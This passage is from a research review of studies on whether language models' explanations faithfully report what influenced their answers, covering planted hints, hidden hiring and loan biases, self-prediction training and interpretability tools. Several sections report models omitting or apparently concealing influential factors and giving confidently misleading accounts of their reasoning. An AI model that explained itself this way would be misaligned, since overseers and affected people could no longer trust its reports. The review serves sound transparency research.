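|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 |
| Answer didn't change | 10 | 50 |

correlation = (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 0.58

Counting only omissions would favour a model that named every factor every time, even though its explanations wouldn't help a reader tell which ones affected its answer.

Yes-or-no labels are crude, though, because they can miss an influence too weak to change the decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged an increase in a stated probability in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The increase may have brought other decisions close to changing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that models can react to differences in spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, so researchers also need to know how often irrelevant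 edits change the answer.

### What planted hints can show

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to prompts to push models towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the added features.

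Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. In these cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). But three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

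Planted hints are useful because researchers know what the model answered without them. If adding a hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. This doesn't show how often models omit factors in ordinary use, where prompts seldom contain the answer. It also doesn't show that the reasoning the model did write was irrelevant.

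Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether that reasoning mattered. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint present, gave it to the model along with the original question without the hint, and measured the probability of the hinted answer:

effect through the reasoning = P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written without it)

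When the hint was a Stanford professor's suggestion, this effect was clearly different from zero in three small models, even though their reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint changed the reasoning the models wrote, and that reasoning affected the answer, so a reader could follow the argument without learning that the hint had influenced it.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions come from compression, since an explanation can't include everything. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, and users normally see only one explanation. In the small models, extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking the answer.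 The exact rates deserve little weight because the AI judge used to detect mentions found only 31% of those the researchers found by hand.

### Comparing influence with mentions

Planted hints test one factor at a time, and the researcher chooses it. Matton and colleagues instead compare all the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills. They calculate two numbers for each concept:

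causal effect = average of D(answers after changing the concept ‖ answers to the original question)

explanation-implied effect = share of explanations that present the concept as influential

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The average covers the values the concept could take. The model's faithfulness on a question, called causal concept faithfulness, is the correlation between the two numbers across the question's concepts.

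To estimate it, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version. Because each question has only a few concepts, they used a statistical model that also draws on the results for other questions.

One question describes two volunteers at a library bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while a rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say which man is "generally incompetent", or that this is undetermined. The table shows each concept's causal effect, followed by the share of explanations that cited it.

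| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often picked the man asking for help, so the ambiguity can't have been its only reason. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations hide this.

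GPT-4o's explanations constantly mentioned what the men were doing, though changing those actions had almost no effect on its answers. The explanations could still be accurate if they described the actions as inconclusive, since changing them then shouldn't have made a difference. Claude's score is also hard to interpret, because all three of its causal effects round to 0.03. The score therefore depends on tiny differences and on what the statistical model inferred from other questions.

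Across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The 90% intervals overlap widely, so the models' ranking is uncertain. Individual cases are more informative. For example, in a question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32). Claude's explanations never cited it but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

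Like leave-one-out scores, these causal effects can miss redundant evidence, so an explanation that correctly cited two symptoms of the same disease might look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

### Searching for unmentioned biases

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) developed a five-step method that automates the search for factors that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They call these factors biases, by which they mean any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

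1. Sort the applications into 10 groups of similar ones, and show three from each group to a language model. It proposes factors that might affect decisions, without seeing any decisions.
2. For each factor, write two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or weakens it. Another model rejects factors whose edits also change something else.
3. Ask the model under test to accept or reject both versions, and keep the pairs where its decision flips.
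4. Drop the factor if the model cites it as a consideration in more than 30% of those pairs.
5. Test whether flips in one direction significantly outnumber flips in the other, with a stricter threshold when there are more factors to test.

The last step matters because a model may flip some decisions at random. If 40 flips favour women and 40 favour men, the edits show no overall preference.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between the two versions.

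A difference of 3.7 points is a net change of about 93 decisions. The reported significance level implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Many of these flips may therefore have been ordinary inconsistency, in which case religion had no influence for the model to report. If all the mentions of religion fell among the 93 or so decisions that account for the net difference, the model would have mentioned it in nearly half of them. The result is good evidence of a small average bias, but weaker evidence of why the model made any one decision.

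The next table summarises the results for seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each factor raised the chance of acceptance in the models counted. Some models were tested with several versions of the same factor, and the range covers every version.

| Task | Factor | Models | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black, or a Black-sounding name | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
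| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Better English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

No effect was larger than 6 percentage points, and a third had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. But every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minorities, and that consistency is more convincing than any single estimate. Small effects can still matter to a lender, because a 3.7-point effect means 37 extra approvals per 1,000 applications.

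Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants for a particular reason, and told it either to hide the reason or to state it. The method found 85% of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

However, their definition of a mention is generous. It includes a model writing that an applicant's religion is "not a factor", so a model that falsely denied being influenced by religion could pass the test. This probably affects the results for Grok 4.1 Fast, which often brought up applicants' backgrounds. It had no unmentioned biases in admissions, but in loan decisions it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

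### Preferences instilled by training

For a loan model, researchers have to estimate both the influence of each factor and how often explanations mention it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) had a much better idea of the right answer because they gave models new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each making one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as a flat's ceiling height and floor area, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

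The team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from 50 new choices per character, with the kind of regression researchers use to estimate cue weights. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After the models were trained on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They note that the best figure for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

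A model might get some weights right by guessing what most buyers want. To check this, the team put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences. The original models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights, so common sense or preferences left over from earlier training can't be the main explanation of the trained models' accuracy. The trained models also couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because each report came from a separate conversation.

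The comparison doesn't show how the trained models knew their weights. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, training on the choices may also have stored a description of the preferences, which the model could later retrieve without observing how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open. A model with such a description could accurately report its usual preferences but miss an unusual influence on a particular decision.

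The training also improved reports about preferences the team hadn't instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but it is harder here to rule out that the models based their reports on common sense, since their own preferences probably resemble those of ordinary buyers.

### Can a model change its own answer?

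Another way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it to edit a text just enough to change its own answer. If it labels a film review negative, it might replace "dull" with "gripping". Researchers then give it the edited review in a new conversation and check whether the label changes. The edit is called a counterfactual self-explanation, and the share of edits that change the answer is called the flip rate.

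Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models worked on film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models had higher flip rates, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate. After controlling for the task, model family and prompt, each doubling in size was associated with an increase of 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence.

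Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing made their edits smaller and closer to what people had marked, but less likely to change the answer. The explanations therefore became more plausible but less faithful.

A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model can identify what moved its own answer, though. Almost any competent classifier will change its label when "dull" becomes "gripping", so a large model could succeed using only general information about what makes a review positive. A stronger test would compare how often a model's edits flip its own answers with how often edits from another model of similar ability flip those same answers.

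The effect of size also depends on the test. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own reasoning. A model passed if the insertion affected its reasoning or answer and the model explained any change of position. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, and the failures depended more on the models' training than on their size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which judges explanations by how well they help others predict a model's answers, found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

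### Concealment, ignorance or brevity

A model may leave out a factor that moved its answer because it is concealing the factor, because it can't report it, or because it kept the explanation short.

Brevity accounts for some omissions. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained denials that several rules justified. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B named two or more rules in 34% and 20% of their explanations, but in 71% and 75% when asked to list every rule. Brevity explains the medical case less well, because Claude left out the most influential concept but always included a minor one.

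Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. But answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them, so brevity could also explain the gap. A keyword search also doesn't distinguish between treating a hint as a reason and only mentioning it.

There is better evidence that models lack accurate information about what moves their answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether removing a hint would change its answer, using questions where it did about half the time. Without special training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it predicted the outcome exactly 83.4% of the time. A Llama model of the same size, trained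 on the same examples, did so 58.1% of the time. Training therefore improved Qwen's poor predictions, and predicting its own behaviour rather than another model's seems to have helped.

Models are often partly right about what moves their answers. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), GPT-5-mini chose between hospitals described by six attributes. The attribute it named as decisive matched the one estimated from its choices 64.4% of the time. In other tests where the two disagreed, changing the estimated attribute altered the choice more often than changing the named one. Asking models in advance what will matter seems to work worse. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* that the questions models expected a decision to depend on had little relation to those that turned out to matter.

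To show that a model concealed a factor, researchers would need evidence that it could have reported the factor and that it left the factor out selectively. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) separates hints that a model mentions in its explanation from those it reports only when asked directly. A model might answer yes to any direct question of this kind, so researchers should also ask about hints that had no effect. Asking for a complete list of factors first would help rule out the possibility that the model omitted a hint only to keep its explanation short.

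They could then compare factors that have equal influence but differ in how embarrassing they are. If an applicant's job and religion had moved Claude's decision by the same amount but Claude named only her job, brevity alone wouldn't explain the omission. Not all existing results suggest that models hide the embarrassing factors. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

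Even a selective omission is not necessarily deliberate. If developers trained a model never to discuss religion in lending decisions, its explanations would leave religion out whether or not religion affected the decision.

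## Do explanations help predict what the model will do?

To compare a model's stated reasons with the factors that moved its answer, we have to estimate each factor's influence, and that estimate can be wrong. Testing whether the reasons help people predict what the model will do avoids this problem. For example, nobody can observe the true cause of a loan refusal, but if a bank says it refused an applicant because of her low income, she should expect a higher income to help and a different job title to make little difference. We can check both predictions by running the model on edited applications.

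Simulatability is how well an observer who is given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The observer can be a person or another AI model, and may predict well without using the explanation. For example, most people would guess that a higher income helps a loan application. Researchers therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

### How much does an explanation add?

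A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is harder to achieve than one from 50% to 59%, because fewer mistakes remain to be corrected. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* allows for this with a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative number means it made predictions worse.

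The researchers tested 18 models on decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Six of the seven datasets were tables, which they turned into short descriptions. The seventh consisted of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group of people or another. For the tables, each new question described another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. This avoided impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Five AI models acted as observers. They saw the original question, the tested model's answer and the new question, first without the explanation and then with it.

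Explanations improved predictions on average for all 18 models. The smallest gain was 0.11, meaning 11% fewer wrong predictions, for Qwen 3 0.6B, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%. The largest was 0.37, for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. The gain was 0.35 for GPT-5.2 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.5. A gain of 1 was impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a gain of 0.78, compared with 0.36 from the explanations.

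The gain also varied by dataset, from 0.43 on diabetes to 0.06 on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of the dilemmas made predictions worse, with a gain of −0.30. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, killing the four men.

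In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading. But the count includes cases the observers would have got wrong without them, so the explanations probably caused only some of the errors.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help because it contains information about the model, or only because it helps the observer think about the question. To separate these possibilities, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

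| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by more than sampling error would explain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't require that self-knowledge. The substitutes may also have been accurate, since two models can reach the same diagnosis for the same reasons.

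The observers expected the model's answer to change too often, and part of the gain from explanations came from correcting this. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. An explanation that names two or three main factors, whoever wrote it, discourages an observer from reacting to every small difference. A rule that always predicts no change would never make this mistake, so it would be a useful extra comparison.

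### Finding odd behaviour and its causes

These decisions are simple because the description lists all the features and the answer is one of two options. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies the more complicated things models do in ordinary use, with an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
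2. Have a second AI model, the investigator, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. Let the investigator edit the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, running the first model 30 times on each version. A separate AI model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge, also an AI model, check whether the results support the investigator's explanation.

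In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. The input names were apparently the cause, because the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

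Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, rather than treating the investigator's explanations as ground truth. They label the claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by 15 or less, and discard anything in between. The claim about renaming the inputs is true, while the one about removing the surrounding code is false because that edit only moved the error rate from 87% to 93%. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth trying.

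### Do tools that read a model's internal activity help?

An observer given only the conversation and a claim has to work out from the text whether the edit would matter. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the observer did better if it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They tried three tools:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
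- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active components, each with a short label.

The table shows how well three observers judged 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The score is the chance that the observer gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

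| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any observer, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. They also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the observer could make more queries. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

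The tools often identified both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only three of 479 true claims. Its descriptions could also mislead the observer. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default setting wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, the observer had leaned towards the right answer.

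The same kinds of tool had worked in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and an auditor tried to find it. A secret word is easy to spot because it can show up in the activations without appearing anywhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and it is hard to work out which part it is. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read activations, because altering them would come close to running the experiment itself, so their result doesn't cover methods that intervene on the model.

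### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used such claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. After about 37,000 examples, Qwen3-8B was much better at judging claims from new investigations, including investigations based on a different source of prompts. The far larger Qwen3.5-397B was also much better after about 40,000 examples.

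The training also carried over to planted hints, which it hadn't included. Before training, when the hint was the user's own opinion, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing it would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it wasn't. The larger model, even after training, gave that answer in only 11% of the cases where it was true.

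On the new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. They also showed no sign of special access to their own workings. A Llama model trained on the data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of removing a hint much better than a Llama model did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may take more data to appear on a more varied task.

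Training models to write explanations worked less well. The researchers asked each model why it had behaved as it did, and gave the reply to five observers of different strengths. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of them. After training, they helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, because the models confidently described the effects of specific edits and were often wrong.

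### Why did explanations help in one study and not the other?

Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 0.29 on the structured decisions but didn't help observers predict the behaviour that CHIVE found. (It apparently reasoned before answering in the first study but not in the second, which may account for some of the difference.)

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the contrast. The tables had at most 13 features, so an explanation that named three had a good chance of including the one that changed. In a long prompt, any phrase could be the cause. CHIVE also selects behaviour that looks unexpected, which probably favours behaviour that models explain badly. For example, in a test that allowed reasoning, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. It wrote in its reasoning that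 the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

How much explanations help might also depend on the observer's strength. In the study of structured decisions, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 79.4% to 84.2%. But in the CHIVE test, even the weakest observers gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations, so observer strength can't be the only factor.

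*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) provides better evidence that the task matters. Hase and Potts rewarded a model for reasoning that let another model predict its answer to an edited question. If the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it until it passed, then trained on the rewritten version. The edits either removed a planted hint or turned the question into a related one, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most.

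With planted hints, the training raised the observer's score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer detected 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. With related questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The 35-point and 2-point gains use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but the training didn't transfer from one kind of edit to the other. It also didn't transfer well to hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The score rose from 53 to 57 for those hints, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer.

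Some of the small gain on related questions came from the training making the model's answers more consistent, rather than from its reasoning. Hase and Potts found this by also testing an observer that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning. On two of four datasets, this observer's predictions also improved.

Explanations can help on tasks that don't involve tables, though. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and changed them in seven ways. Explanations raised accuracy in predicting the model's answers by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI observer and 15 for a stronger one. The observers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. The gain also depended on the type of edit. Replacing a key term with a related one usually produced the largest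 gain for the weaker observer, while changing words such as "all" to "some" produced one of the largest for the stronger one. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different edits.

So explanations can help even when the input isn't a table. They hardly helped with the driving dilemmas, even though those offered only two options and a few kinds of people. An explanation probably helps most when it states a rule that applies to whatever the edit changes. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model and observers both kinds of task and recording whether each explanation mentions the part of the input that changed.

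### Information about the model or about the question?

Observers' predictions may also improve because an explanation contains facts they need to answer the new question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attribution scores with models' own explanations. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an AI observer predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The researchers put the attribution scores into words with a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation from the passage. The table shows how much each explanation raised the percentage of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

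| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions, reworded by an AI model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the highest-scoring sentence helped the observer predict the model's answers much more than the model's own after-the-fact explanation did. This is weaker evidence for attribution methods than it appears, because the instructions printed in the paper gave the observer the questions and the first answer without the passage, so a quoted sentence could have supplied missing facts. In one case, the follow-up question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had noted in its reasoning that the passage described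 only an Office of *Western* Medicine, so the observer correctly predicted that the model would treat the question as unanswerable. Anyone who had read the passage could have made the same prediction.

For Llama, the sentence with the highest attribution score raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while a random sentence from the passage raised it by only 4.5. This suggests that the attribution scores contain useful information, but the gain could also come from similarity between the questions. Many of the unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones, so the sentence that matters for one question often matters for the next. The poor result for rewording is consistent with this explanation. In one example, the AI model shortened a sentence about an engineer and dropped the date of his earlier invention, which a follow-up question might have asked about.

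Llama's reasoning also raised the observer's accuracy at predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of its effect for Llama itself. Giving the observer the passage in every condition would show how much of the gain remains.

### Why predict an edit that you can run?

Anyone who can run the edited prompt can see what the model does, so they don't need to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but treat their test as practice for cases that nobody can check by editing a prompt. For example, developers may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They argue that if a tool can't find causes when the answer is known, that is a bad sign for harder cases.

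The argument is reasonable, but an unspoken suspicion may be more like a secret word than a misleading variable name, because it could appear in the activations and nowhere in the prompt. These tools have done well in that situation. Their failure on CHIVE is therefore stronger evidence that they struggle to find causes in a prompt than that they struggle to detect unspoken thoughts.

Explanations could also save effort by suggesting which edits to run. That is a lower standard, because a wrong suggestion wastes only one experiment. But to be useful, a tool would have to suggest causes that people or models wouldn't have thought of without it. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the published cause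 among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

### Do explanations help people?

The objection doesn't apply to a rejected loan applicant, who can't run the bank's model and has only the explanation. She needs explanations that help people predict what the model will do, and the evidence that they do is much weaker.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), an early study, tested a related skill by asking 320 people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled a picture correctly. On pictures of a wide range of objects, people were right 72.4% of the time when they saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. Adding a GradCAM heat map made almost no difference (72.6%), while adding three similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1%. On dog breeds, people did best without any visual explanation, at 61.7%. Accuracy was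 56.7% with another attribution method, which searches for the pixels that best support the label.

In their study of general-knowledge questions, Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to the edited questions. The predictions were 61.4% accurate without explanations and 63.4% accurate with them, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 predictions in each condition. But the participants' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 when they saw explanations.

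People's notes on their predictions suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, so the reader could infer that few pupils were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One reader saw an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

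The AI observer was also a poor substitute for these readers. Its predictions matched theirs on only about 60% of the same yes-or-no questions, with or without explanations. An explanation that helps one AI model predict another may therefore make the applicant more certain without helping her predict much better.
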